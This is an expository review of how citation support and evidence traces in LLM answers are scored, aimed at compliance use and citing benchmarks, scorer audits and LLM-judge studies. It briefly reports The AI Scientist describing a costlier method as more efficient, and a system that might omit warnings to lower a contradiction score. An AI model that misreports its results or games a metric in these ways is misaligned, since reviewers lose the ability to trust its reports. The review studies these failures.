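A program can check whether a source exists by looking it up in a bibliographic database or an official register of laws. Asking a language model is much less reliable. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and let them search online. Their average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The best model reached 56% by flagging nearly every reference as invalid, including 44 of the 50 valid ones.

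Similarity scores are good at finding passages on the right topic. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) mixed the source passages for each sentence with five unrelated passages that shared many of its words. Embedding similarity ranked a correct passage first 93% of the time, and word overlap did so 78% of the time. An entailment model ranked one first only 59% of the time on a subsample, probably because many of the sentences combined several passages and no single passage entailed them.

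Word overlap is a poor guide to whether a source supports a claim. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, compared scientific claims with passages that supported or refuted them. The average share of words in common was 0.064 for supporting passages and 0.055 for refuting ones. A model trained to judge attribution separated them much better, with average scores of 0.83 for supporting passages and 0.50 for refuting ones.

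Real and relevant sources often support only part of a statement, and a test that checks only whether the source exists will miss this. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 real citations from three models answering open questions in biomedicine. An LLM judge found that 37.4% of the cited papers fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% were the wrong paper. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%. Both judges were given only titles and abstracts, so some of the "partial" papers may contain the missing support in their main text.

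### Eight scorers on human-labelled data

Support is the hardest of the three checks to automate, so the choice of scorer matters. Ding and his co-authors, of Amazon Web Services, audited eight scorers: word overlap, two embedding similarities, a blend of overlap and embeddings, BERTScore, two entailment models, and MiniCheck, which is built to check claims against documents. One entailment model was trained on MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs, and the other on FEVER, a fact-checking collection.

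The core of the audit used 1,610 human judgements of whether the cited evidence supported a generated sentence. These came from AttributionBench, which combines four datasets of such judgements. As a further check, the team used 2,150 judgements from a separate dataset, HAGRID.

The audit measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a scorer gives a randomly chosen supported statement a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one:

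$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(x_{\text{supported}} > x_{\text{unsupported}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(x_{\text{supported}} = x_{\text{unsupported}})$$

If three supported statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two unsupported ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the supported statement scores higher in five of the six supported-unsupported pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a firm cannot use it to decide which score should trigger a review.

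| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | Entailment (MNLI) | Entailment (FEVER) | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.634 | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.897 | 0.884 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.802 | 0.909 | 0.531 | 0.720 | 0.852 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.818 | 0.838 | 0.822 | 0.765 | 0.783 |
| ExpertQA | 0.539 | 0.569 | 0.565 | 0.608 | 0.577 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.752 | 0.793 | 0.800 | 0.787 | 0.791 |

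The MNLI model was the best scorer on AttributedQA but barely better than chance on LFQA, where BERTScore was best. The order of all eight scorers largely reversed between these two datasets (τ = −0.64). None of the eight was within the 95% confidence interval of the best score on each of the four AttributionBench datasets.

Long answers alone don't explain the MNLI model's near-failure on LFQA, because the same model scored best on HAGRID, whose answers are also long. Long evidence may be part of the cause, since LFQA's evidence averages 321 words while HAGRID's consists of short quotations. Letting the model process twice as much text did not help (0.527). The FEVER model and MiniCheck did much better on LFQA, so the problem is specific to the MNLI model rather than general to entailment checking.

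### What it costs to choose the wrong scorer

A firm without labelled data might choose the scorer with the best average on published benchmarks. Ding and colleagues tested this rule by hiding one AttributionBench dataset at a time and choosing the scorer with the best average on the other three. They measured regret as the highest AUROC among the eight scorers on the hidden dataset minus the chosen scorer's AUROC there.

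| Hidden dataset | Chosen scorer | Its AUROC | Best AUROC | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.212 |
| LFQA | Entailment (MNLI) | 0.531 | 0.909 | 0.378 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | MiniCheck | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.055 |
| ExpertQA | MiniCheck | 0.577 | 0.618 | 0.041 |

The average regret is 0.172. Using any one of the four scorers throughout would have been better, with an average loss of 0.044 for MiniCheck, 0.065 for BERTScore, 0.112 for the MNLI model and 0.119 for word overlap. MiniCheck's lead is partly hindsight because it was identified on these same four datasets, but MiniCheck was also the best scorer on four of eight further datasets.

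On these data, always using plain word overlap would have produced almost exactly the same loss as always using the MNLI entailment model, which undercuts the common belief that overlap is useless for checking support. The LFQA result contradicts another common belief, that entailment models solve the problem.

The type of error probably matters a lot. Word overlap can detect an unsupported sentence that introduces new names and facts, because the sentence shares fewer words with its source, but it can't detect a changed number or a missing "not". The audit's closest test of such small changes is VitaminC, a set of short edited claims, where word overlap scored 0.619, BERTScore 0.596 and the MNLI model 0.811. A firm worried about answers that reverse a duty should give this result more weight than the LFQA result, though none of the data came from regulatory answers.

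Claude Opus 4.8, prompted as an LLM judge, did not come close to failing on any of the four AttributionBench datasets, with AUROCs from 0.731 to 0.918. It scored higher than all eight scorers on AttributedQA and ExpertQA, but lower than the best of them on the other two datasets. It cost about 100 times as much and returned no usable score for 72 of 480 items. If these were the hardest items, the AUROCs overstate its performance.

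A second model judge doesn't remove the need for human labels. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled the same 160 items and agreed closely with each other (κ = 0.83) but only moderately with people (κ ≈ 0.47). On Stanford-GenSearch they agreed more closely with each other (κ = 0.90) but still diverged from the human labels.

### Judges are more lenient than researchers

LLM judges can be too lenient about citations, as o3-mini was about compliance with the AI Act. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark for systems that write long, cited reports on scientific questions. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, measures citation recall, the share of claims fully supported by their citations.

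At first, the experts and the judge often selected different claims to check, which made their scores hard to compare. The team then gave 15 researchers 80 claims and the cited excerpts. The researchers agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support and 75% of the time on whether a given citation supported it. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge had passed a claim that the researcher failed.

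If the researchers were correct, these figures mean that the judge wrongly passed about 26% of all claims and wrongly failed about 5%, so its citation recall would be about 22 percentage points too high. The sample is small, and some claims were unclear. Agreement rose to 75% and 81% without the reports from Elicit, a system whose claims often confused the researchers.

The judge may agree less with more specialised reviewers. In the first comparison, agreement on citation recall was 63% when experts assessed questions close to their field and 53% when they assessed questions they had written about their own research topics. Hwang and colleagues suggest that specialists have more specific expectations about how well the literature should support a claim. The evidence is weak because it comes from only 20 and 25 questions, but it gives a bank reason to validate a judge against its own specialist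 lawyers.

Common validation methods may not reveal the leniency. Many benchmark makers ask experts which of two reports they prefer and check whether the benchmark's scores agree. In this study, such preferences were useful for ranking whole systems but of little use for evaluating individual metrics, since an expert can prefer a report because it is better organised, even if its citations are worse.

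### Estimating the real error rate

Checkers that differ in strictness will give different error rates for the same system. Goo and colleagues ran five checkers on the same answers from AI research assistants, and the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker. The researchers also compared each checker with human labels on SciFact, a set of scientific claims.

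| Checker | Supported citations it passes | Unsupported citations it flags |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa entailment model | 25% | 97% |

The strictest checker flags three quarters of the good citations, and the most lenient misses almost half of the bad ones. Goo and colleagues therefore attribute much of the difference in reported rates to false alarms.

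In principle, human labels allow a correction. If a checker passes a share *a* of supported citations and flags a share *b* of unsupported ones, and the true share of unsupported citations is *u*, then it flags

$$f = u\,b + (1-u)(1-a)$$

Solving for *u* gives the true rate, but the correction fails here. If the SciFact figures applied, the DeBERTa model would flag at least 75% of citations whatever the value of *u*. It flagged at most 18%, so its error rates on the assistants' answers must differ greatly from those on SciFact, perhaps because the assistants stay closer to the wording of their sources. A firm would need human labels on a sample of its own outputs before it could correct its error rate this way.

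The checkers also disagreed about which citations were bad. On 300 cited sentences, three of them agreed well on what was supported, but when one flagged a citation, another passed it 60% to 80% of the time. Two checkers could therefore report the same error rate but flag largely different sentences for review.

Instead of looking for a perfect checker, Goo and colleagues set a target for the share of bad citations that an imperfect one must catch. They take *n* citations that people have labelled unsupported, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and use the score at rank

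$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold, where α is the share of errors they are willing to miss. With 99 known errors and α = 0.10, *k* is 90, so the program flags every citation that scores no higher than the 90th. If new errors resemble the known ones, a new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and the program has at least a 90% chance of catching it.

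The method worked when the new errors came from the same dataset as the known ones, but that condition is hard to meet. The known errors were mostly easy to recognise because they paired a claim with an unrelated part of the same paper. With a threshold that caught 90% of these, the program caught only 37% of harder errors, in which the passage was on topic but didn't support the claim. Resetting the threshold with harder examples brought the detection rate back to the target, but people had to review more citations. An internal auditor should collect errors made by the organisation's own system, especially subtle ones.

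### How much text a citation should cover

A support score also depends on how precisely a system must cite. A reference to one sentence is quick to look up, but that sentence may not make sense without the sentences around it. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided documents into chunks of 1 to 32 sentences and had four models, with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, cite the chunks. They compared only statements with similar amounts of cited text, so that larger chunks would not score higher just because they included more evidence.

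Citation F1 was usually highest for chunks of four to eight sentences, about a paragraph. For statements with 8 to 15 cited sentences, Llama 70B scored 0.372 when it cited single sentences and 0.667 when it cited chunks of eight. Answer correctness changed by only −2.3% to +4.4%, depending on the model. Chunk size also affected which model scored best. With two-sentence chunks and 16 to 31 cited sentences, the 8B Llama scored 0.536, ahead of the 70B Llama (0.398) and the 120B model (0.393), but with four-sentence chunks it fell behind both.

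Part of the F1 gain from citing paragraphs instead of single sentences comes from the scoring rule, which counts a chunk as relevant if any of it is relevant. If only one of eight neighbouring sentences matters, citing them separately gives a precision of 1/8, while citing them as one chunk gives 1. Wang and colleagues point out that recall, which doesn't have this bias, peaked before the largest chunk size in 15 of 16 comparisons. This shows that very large chunks do harm, but the size of the F1 gain is still hard to interpret.

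For 81% of 200 statements, the automatic judge's F1 score matched the one from the team's blind labels, and agreement was about equally good for small and large chunks. The team did not measure how long people took to check the citations. While labelling, they had the impression that they often needed to read the text surrounding one- or two-sentence citations, and that with the largest chunks the effort went into finding the relevant part. For legal texts, a numbered paragraph seems a sensible default unit to cite, because it is often self-contained and a reviewer can find it in any edition.

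### When reporting an error counts as making one

Some checkers look for contradictions instead of support, and they can penalise a text for mentioning a mistake. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes such a case. Three AI agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions gave the wrong destination. An LLM judge flagged every statement incompatible with six facts about the trip. When the agents received each other's full outputs, the rate of flagged facts rose from 0.289 to 0.554. In an earlier version of the paper, Rodrigues interpreted a similar increase as errors spreading between agents.

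He then had three other judges label whether each output asserted a wrong value as its own or attributed it to someone else. A sentence such as "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" belongs in the second group. The rate of flagged facts is the sum of the two:

$$H_{\text{mentioned}} = H_{\text{asserted}} + H_{\text{attributed}}$$

Sharing outputs raised the rate of mentioned errors by 0.200 but changed the rate of asserted errors by −0.021, with a confidence interval that included zero. Of 50 outputs by the booking agent's teammates, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source and one gave the correct destination. Rodrigues withdrew the earlier conclusion. The new labels also come from language models, and humans have not yet validated them. Some later runs suggested a small increase in asserted errors.

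A compliance memo could easily trigger the same false alarm. "The client's procedure allows five days, but the regulation requires three" is correct and useful, yet a contradiction judge may count the five days as an error. A system tuned to lower its contradiction score could learn to omit such warnings. Instructing the judge to separate the claims a text makes from those it only reports would reduce this risk.

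### What support checks leave out

Leaving out a duty does not lower a support score. An answer that correctly cites the duty to report a transaction and ignores the duty to freeze the funds has perfect citation recall and precision. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, therefore also measure how many relevant facts from the sources an answer covers. An LLM judge rates each fact for relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic, and the two ratings together give the fact a weight $w_k$:

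$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_{k \in \text{covered}} w_k}{\sum_{k} w_k}$$

If the sources contain three duties with weights of 1, 1 and 0.25, an answer that omits one of the duties weighted 1 covers 67% of the duties, but its weighted recall is 1.25/2.25, or 56%. The list of facts comes from the retrieved documents, so, as with RePASs, a duty the search missed does not count.

An answer can also leave out a conflict between sources. If one regulator's guidance permits a practice and a later notice restricts it, a sentence that cites only the guidance is fully supported by its citation. ALCE and similar metrics miss the omission because they compare a statement only with the passages it cites. Goo and colleagues leave such selective citation to future work. Checking each statement against all the retrieved passages and flagging any that conflict with it would partly address the problem,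 but it would also produce the kind of false alarm that Rodrigues found.

Even when a source supports a claim, it may not have influenced the answer. The model may have written the claim from memory and then found a passage that agrees with it. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, cite research by Wallat and colleagues in which up to 57% of citations did not reflect what the model had relied on. This is a practical risk when a rule changes, because a model that answers from memory may keep giving the old deadline even when it has been given the new text.

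Testing whether a source influenced an answer requires changing the source and asking again. Ozturk and Aydiner did this for a system their own organisation develops, and the answer followed the altered source in all five cases. They call the result a partial observation because they had not completed the planned test. Five cases are also too few to rule out frequent exceptions.

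## Benchmarks that score the evidence trail behind an answer

A support check examines only the passages a system cited, so it cannot detect the omission of a clause on which the whole decision depends. To find such gaps, an evaluator needs a gold trace, a predefined list of the evidence a sound justification would contain. The score measures how closely the system's evidence trail matches this list, separately from whether its decision was right.

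### The email without an unsubscribe link

Atf and Lewis (2025) built *ScenarioBench*, a test of this kind, around Canada's anti-spam law. They say the law requires a commercial email to identify the sender, offer a way to unsubscribe and have appropriate consent, with exceptions for transactional messages. The system being tested receives a draft message and some facts about it, then chooses to allow it, block it, rewrite it safely or escalate the case. It must also return a trace, which lists in order the clauses behind the decision and the role each one played.

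In the worked case, an email with the subject line "Upgrade today!" has no unsubscribe link, and the expected decision is a safe rewrite. The gold trace has three steps: the sender-identification clause applies, the email violates the unsubscribe clause, and the exception for transactional messages does not apply. The system cannot see the gold trace or the expected decision while it works.

Under a grounding rule, the system may cite only clauses that its own search retrieved for the case. Even a correct clause number breaks the rule if the language model produced it from its training rather than from the search results. This lets a reviewer find every cited clause in the search results and in the version of the rules that the system searched.

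If *G* is the set of clauses in the gold trace and *T* the set in the system's trace, then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{|G \cap T|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{correctness} = \frac{|G \cap T|}{|T|}$$

These are the recall and precision of citation F1 under other names. The third score, order, is Kendall's τ between the two lists. The table applies the definitions to five possible traces for the email, calculating order over the clauses that both lists contain.

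| Trace returned | Completeness | Correctness | Order | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three clauses in the gold order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unsubscribe clause and exception only | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| All three, plus an irrelevant clause at the end | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| All three in reverse order | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.33 |
| All three, but with the unsubscribe clause marked "satisfied" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

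The last two rows show a weakness in the scoring. Reversing the order lowers the mean by two thirds, though few lawyers would care whether the justification mentions the exception first or last. Marking the missing unsubscribe link as present doesn't lower it at all, because the published definitions count clauses regardless of their roles. Scoring each clause together with its role would catch this error.

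ScenarioBench also requires a database query that finds the relevant clauses. The evaluator accepts any query that returns the same clauses as the reference query, however it is worded. This handles paraphrase better than counting shared words, but it works only because both queries can be run.

### How much the perfect scores prove

Atf and Lewis tested their system on 16 synthetic scenarios. Accuracy and macro-F1 were both 1.000 from the start. Trace completeness rose from 0.541 to 1.000 after one "reflection" step, in which the system could adjust its search and complete its trace. This step added about one millisecond. No trace cited a clause outside the gold material. They conclude that once the decisions are right, the remaining effort is best spent on justifications.

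The gap between 1.000 and 0.541 demonstrates the idea well. An evaluator who checked only the decisions would have thought the system was finished, although its traces left out nearly half of the expected clauses on average. But the result is very weak evidence about language models. One rule engine produced the gold labels from the synthetic policy and another produced the system's decisions from the same policy, so perfect accuracy means that the two programs agree. A full run took about 10 milliseconds, so a large language model is very unlikely to have written any of the answers.

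Even with 16 correct decisions on 16 real cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 17%. Nine of the 16 scenarios call for escalation, so a program that always escalated would be right 56% of the time.

The worked example doesn't match the reported accuracy either. In it, the system first blocks the email because it treats the missing link as fatal, and chooses the safe rewrite only after reflection. One wrong decision in 16 would make the initial accuracy 0.94. The example may come from another configuration, since a demonstration run on the same email gives the right decision immediately.

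Atf and Lewis's account of how the traces improved is also inconsistent with their results. They describe reflection as turning evidence the system already had into complete traces. But policy coverage, the share of gold clauses that appear in either the trace or the search results, also rose from 0.541 to 1.000. If both scores use the same gold clauses, none of the clauses missing from the first traces had been retrieved, so the improvement would have come from a better search.

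The gold answer may also be wrong. The example lists the consent status as "none", but the gold trace contains no clause about consent. If "none" means the recipient never agreed to such emails, adding an unsubscribe link would not make this one lawful, and blocking it would be the right decision, although the system blocked it for a different reason. Atf and Lewis plan a human audit of a sample of the gold traces, which could settle questions like this.

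The benchmark combines its scores in a Scenario Difficulty Index:

$$\text{SDI} = 0.5\,(1-\text{accuracy}) + 0.3\,(1-T) + 0.2\,(1-\text{nDCG})$$

Here *T* is the mean of the three trace scores, and nDCG measures how well the search ranks the relevant clauses. The formula subtracts each quality score from 1, so better performance should lower the index. Raising completeness from 0.541 to 1.000 raises *T* by 0.153 and should lower the index by 0.046, but Atf and Lewis write that completing the traces raised it. They also report an index of 0.755 for one scenario with perfect accuracy, where the formula cannot exceed 0.5 if the other scores lie between 0 and 1.

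A second version of the index accounts for time by multiplying the first by $1 - 0.3\rho$, where ρ is the relative increase in running time. A system that takes twice as long therefore gets a difficulty score 30% lower, although the text describes slower runs as more difficult. Both mix-ups would make sense if the published figures measured quality rather than difficulty, since quality should rise with complete traces and fall with delay. Until the definition is corrected, the separate scores are safer to use.

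### Four measures for auditable research

To create a gold trace, someone must decide in advance which evidence matters. This is feasible for a short rulebook but much harder for a report that draws on dozens of papers. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for such reports under the name Auditable Autonomous Research (AAR). The paper focuses on deep research agents, which plan an investigation, search the literature and write up the results.

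Rasheed and colleagues give the example of The AI Scientist, an agent asked to make neural network training more efficient. Its method improved accuracy but used 23% more computing operations and 18% more time. The report still presented the result as improved efficiency. Independent evaluators needed hours with the code and run logs to work out what had happened. Rasheed and colleagues therefore call an agent auditable only if verifying its claims takes much less effort than producing them.

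They want the agent to record a graph that links sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims. Each link has a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and a supporting link also has a strength between 0 and 1. Three of the four measures are shares:

$$\text{PCov} = \frac{\text{claims with a complete path to their sources}}{\text{all claims}}$$

$$\text{PSnd} = \frac{\text{citations with } v > \tau}{\text{all citations}}, \qquad \text{CTran} = \frac{\text{conflicts reported}}{\text{all conflicts between sources}}$$

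Provenance coverage (PCov) measures whether a reviewer can follow each claim back to a source. Provenance soundness (PSnd) is the share of citations in which the source really supports the claim, meaning that the strength of support *v* is above a threshold τ. Contradiction transparency (CTran) is the share of the conflicts between sources that the system detects and reports. The fourth measure, audit effort, is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim using the graph and the cited sources:

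$$\text{AEff} = \frac{\text{minutes spent verifying the sampled claims}}{\text{number of sampled claims}}$$

Suppose an answer makes four claims and links each to one clause, but only two of the clauses support their claims. Coverage is 1.0 and soundness is 0.5. A system needs better record-keeping if coverage is low and better citations if soundness is low.

Rasheed and colleagues blur this distinction in their own example. An agent uses four sources and makes three claims to answer whether retrieval makes long answers more accurate. With conventional citations, its soundness is 0.25 and its coverage is 0.33. In the main text, they explain the 0.25 by saying that only one of four claims has a complete path, but the share of claims with a complete path is coverage, and there are only three claims. They explain the 0.33 by the validity of the claims, which is closer to soundness. In the figure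 caption, they correctly explain that soundness is 0.25 because one of four citation pairs passes the threshold. The example also counts conflicts between a source and a claim, whereas the formula counts only conflicts between two sources.

In Rasheed and colleagues' illustration, the alternative design scores 1.0 on all three shares. They report no experiment, so their work doesn't show whether the measures agree with auditors' judgements or how well a real system would score.

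The entailment score *v* is subject to the same instability as the scorers that Ding and colleagues audited. Computing contradiction transparency requires knowing every conflict in the sources, and forty sources form 780 pairs to check. If an automatic checker misses a conflict, that conflict drops out of the denominator, which can raise the score. The formula also doesn't penalize reporting false conflicts.

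Audit effort is the most original of the four because it measures the expert time an organisation will have to pay for. But speed alone rewards carelessness, since an expert who approves every claim after five seconds gets an excellent score. A study should plant some false claims and report how many the experts caught as well as how long they took. Rasheed and colleagues also suggest counting the steps and sources in a claim's path as an automatic substitute for timing. That might work when the documents are similar, but three links to numbered paragraphs can be quicker to check than one link to an 80-page policy.

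### Copied words as a measure of traceability

*EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of an answer's wording occurs in the cited documents, without using gold traces or entailment models. The researchers work at Bloomberg, where 55 employees tested an internal assistant for a month. The assistant sometimes invented links, cited the wrong document, or cited the right one without showing where the evidence was.

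EvidenT adds a filter between gathering evidence and writing the answer. A language model copies passages relevant to the question, and a program calculates the share of each passage's five-word sequences that occur in the cited document. The program keeps the whole passage if the share is above 0.7 and otherwise removes the parts that do not match. If nothing matches, it searches the other retrieved documents for the passage and either corrects the link or drops the passage. A second call to the model then writes the answer.

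On about 500 real questions, the larger of two models cited at least one expert-approved source in 93% of answers, compared with 73% for ordinary prompting. The share of answers with links to documents that the search had not returned fell from 18% to zero. Such invented links are definite errors, and the filter removes them without using another model to judge them.

The traceability scores are much less informative because high overlap with the source is almost guaranteed. The filter selects passages by word overlap, and the scoring includes the copied passages themselves. The main score, answer coverage, is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the source. It reached 0.999, compared with 0.887 for ordinary prompting. For ten-word sequences, the figures were 0.979 and 0.324.

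It is also a poor measure of meaning. "The firm must not report the transaction" would probably get full answer coverage against a policy that requires the report, because the program may match the word "not" anywhere in a long document. The five-word filter is stricter, but its effect depends on the length of the passage. An extra "not" in the middle of a passage breaks five sequences. In the ten-word sentence used earlier, that leaves two of six matches, and the program cuts the sentence. A passage of 21 words or more would keep over 70% of its sequences, so the program would leave it unchanged. The filter also runs before the second model call, so it cannot remove an error that the model makes while writing the answer.

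Kabra and colleagues designed EvidenT for answers that stay close to their sources, and they deliberately discourage inference. This is sensible when an answer quotes an internal procedure, but like RePASs, the metric would penalise an answer for applying a rule to a customer's situation.

### Precision and recall of individual links

Checking an inference requires a record of which evidence led to which sentence. *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write this record while it answers questions about pictures using tools such as web search, text recognition and a calculator. After each sentence, the model identifies the tool call that supplied the evidence, gives the evidence, and states whether the sentence is a quotation, a compression (a faithful summary) or an inference.

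The evaluation measures the precision and recall of these links against reference links. Ordinary training on examples with provenance gave 68.4% precision and 73.2% recall. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, raised precision to 89.2% and recall to 91.9%. Answer accuracy rose from 73.6% to 78.2%.

The reward is unusually strict. A link is valid only if the tool call exists, the evidence is authentic and the stated relation holds. The traceability part of the reward is the product of all these checks:

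$$R_{\text{trace}} = C_{\text{schema}} \prod_{i}\prod_{j} v_{ij}$$

where $C_{\text{schema}}$ is 1 if the record has the required format and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if link *j* of sentence *i* is valid. One bad link makes the product zero, and the answer earns nothing even if it is correct. This suits compliance work better than an average, which can hide a single invented clause. It also becomes very severe for long texts. If each link is independently valid 95% of the time, a text with three links passes 86% of the time, but one with 30 links passes only 21% of the time. A long memo therefore needs a separate result for each claim.

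Links between an answer's sentences and tool results also help identify unnecessary tool calls. For a question about when a motorcycle manufacturer first entered racing, the model ran text recognition on the picture, but no sentence in its answer cited the result. A list of tool calls alone would have made this step look like part of the reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the model skipped the step. Over the whole test, the final model made 3,486 tool calls, 30% fewer than a model trained on tool use without provenance.

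In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same three relations for answers based on several documents. Every generated sentence must name a document, a sentence in it and a relation, and a link counts only if all three match the reference. Their trained model reached an F1 of 51.2%, compared with 44.6% for the best of 14 other models. When they counted only the documents, its F1 was 92.4%. The model nearly always found the right document but often missed the exact sentence or the relation, and a benchmark that scored only documents would not detect those errors.

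Exact matching also counts reasonable alternatives as errors. If a model cites the right sentence but labels the relation "compression" instead of "inference", the mismatch counts as both a false link and a missed reference link. Perhaps for this reason, Wei and colleagues rely mainly on an LLM judge to assess overall quality. The judge's average scores for the models correlated with human ratings at 0.94. This supports using the judge to rank models of very different quality, but does not show that it can identify a bad link in a single answer.

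The two measures sometimes show different amounts of progress. Reinforcement learning raised the judge's score from 2.62 to 3.14 on a five-point scale, but raised provenance F1 only from 50.5% to 51.2%. Someone who saw only the judge's score might think the citations had improved a lot. On specialised material, a judge may not be reliable even as a rough guide. At Bloomberg, Kabra and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.3 between an LLM judge's ratings and human ratings of passage relevance.

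### Complete records of opposite decisions

A trace can be complete by one definition and still give no indication of whether the decision was right. The evidence comes from *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026), which tested 13 methods on the same 600 policy questions with the same language model. The paper's own method packages a policy as a versioned module that specifies which documents to search, what evidence to require, when to involve a person and what to record.

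The team put every output into a common record format to avoid favouring methods that naturally produce more records. Common trace completeness was then 1.0 for all 13 methods, including a model that answered without seeing any policy text, so the score showed only that the fields were filled. The team also measured the share of audit fields each method produced by itself, which ranged from 0.625 for models without documents to 1.000 for the two versions of Policy-as-Skill with an audit component.

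These two versions differ only in a controller, a program that can override the model's decision. The controller changed the decision in 401 of the 600 cases. It corrected 181 wrong decisions, made 137 right ones wrong and replaced 83 wrong ones with other wrong ones. The three trail scores were still the same for both versions: 1.000 on audit completeness, 1.000 on citation precision and 0.984 on finding the expected policy references.

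The benchmark also makes some results look better than they are. The reference answer is "needs review" in 272 of the 600 cases, so always giving that answer would yield an accuracy of 0.453, higher than eight of the 13 methods. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues highlight their method's F1 scores of up to 0.855 for sending cases to a person, but sending every case to a person would score 0.860, because 453 cases require human review. The policies are short synthetic or simplified texts, one expert wrote the reference labels, and the team had used the same questions while developing the controller.

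### The weights decide the winner

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also calculated a governance-readiness index from four components: decision quality, evidence, governance and similarity to a reference answer. They tried all 286 combinations of weights in steps of 0.1. The full version of Policy-as-Skill came first in 35.1% of them, the version without the controller in 30.8%, and plain keyword search in 33.9%.

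Keyword search gave the right decision in 28.5% of cases, the lowest accuracy of all 13 methods. It did so well in the index because it copies passages, which gives it very high scores for fidelity to the evidence. Copying passages also inflated scores in RePASs. An organisation that gives evidence a large weight in the index could therefore choose the least accurate method.

The point at which a ranking flips is easy to calculate. Suppose system A has a decision score $d_A$ and an evidence score $e_A$, system B is worse at decisions and better at evidence, and decisions have weight *w*. Then B ranks first if

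$$w < \frac{e_B - e_A}{(e_B - e_A) + (d_A - d_B)}$$

If A scores 0.6 on decisions and 0.8 on evidence while B scores 0.3 and 1.0, B wins whenever decisions receive less than 40% of the weight. A therefore wins at 50% and B wins at 30%, and nothing in the data makes 30% a worse choice. ScenarioBench's default weights (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) are equally open to dispute.

A firm can avoid much of this by setting a minimum standard for each property and comparing only the systems that meet all of them. The firm still has to choose the standards, but a compliance officer can defend "no more than one invented citation in a thousand" more easily than a weight of 0.3. The firm should also count how often the decision and the trace are right in the same case. If each is right in 80% of cases, both could be right in 60% to 80% of cases, and the firm can't work out the exact figure from the separate scores.

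### Established and proposed trace metrics

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing the evidence and actions of AI agents. It classes measures of evidence attribution, such as evidence recall and citation precision, as established because benchmarks already use them. It also classes safety measures, such as the rate of policy violations, as established, but considers measures of whether a trace helps people find and repair a failure only partly established.

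They classify four measures as only proposed: trace completeness, provenance accuracy, dependency coverage and temporal consistency. None of the four had an agreed definition in the work they reviewed. For example, works in this field use "trace completeness" and similar names for counts of quite different things.

| Work | What its measure counts | What a perfect score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
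| Atf and Lewis | Gold clauses that appear in the trace | Whether their roles are right |
| Rasheed and colleagues | Claims with a path back to a source | Whether the source supports the claim |
| Mohsenzadegan and colleagues | Required fields that contain an entry | Whether the entries and the decision are right |
| Wang and colleagues | Recorded share of everything that happened in the run | Whether any of it justifies the answer |

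The survey's version is the hardest to measure, because nobody can count unrecorded events from the record alone. Wang and colleagues suggest running the system in a test environment that records everything, then comparing the system's own trace with that record. To measure dependency coverage, the share of real dependencies between steps that the trace contains, researchers must change one step at a time and see which later steps change. Temporal consistency needs no outside reference, because a program can count violations such as the use of a document after its withdrawal.

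Provenance accuracy, the share of recorded relations that are correct, raises a deeper problem because one decision can have several defensible traces. In the demonstration run on the unsubscribe email, for example, the system cited only the unsubscribe clause and the exception, and scored 0.667 for completeness. But a missing unsubscribe link and the absence of an exception are arguably enough to justify the rewrite. The omitted sender-identification clause adds little, and a reviewer might reasonably prefer the shorter trace.

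In their survey, Wang and colleagues discuss three ways to deal with such disagreement. Annotators can list all acceptable traces and accept any of them. They can score individual links and give less weight to those they disagree on. Or they can accept only links whose removal would change the output, although this discards evidence when two sources independently justify the same conclusion. The first option seems best for legal work, because lawyers often reach the same result by different routes. In each case, the benchmark should report annotator agreement, since a system cannot meaningfully score higher than that.

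None of the 25 benchmarks in the survey's catalogue covers the full chain from evidence and tool calls to the final answer and the repair of errors. The catalogue does not include ScenarioBench or the benchmarks behind TRACER and GenProve. Wang and colleagues built the catalogue by following citations from 15 starting works and coded it without an independent second coder, so the gap in coverage they found among these works may not hold for the whole field.

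### What a trace costs

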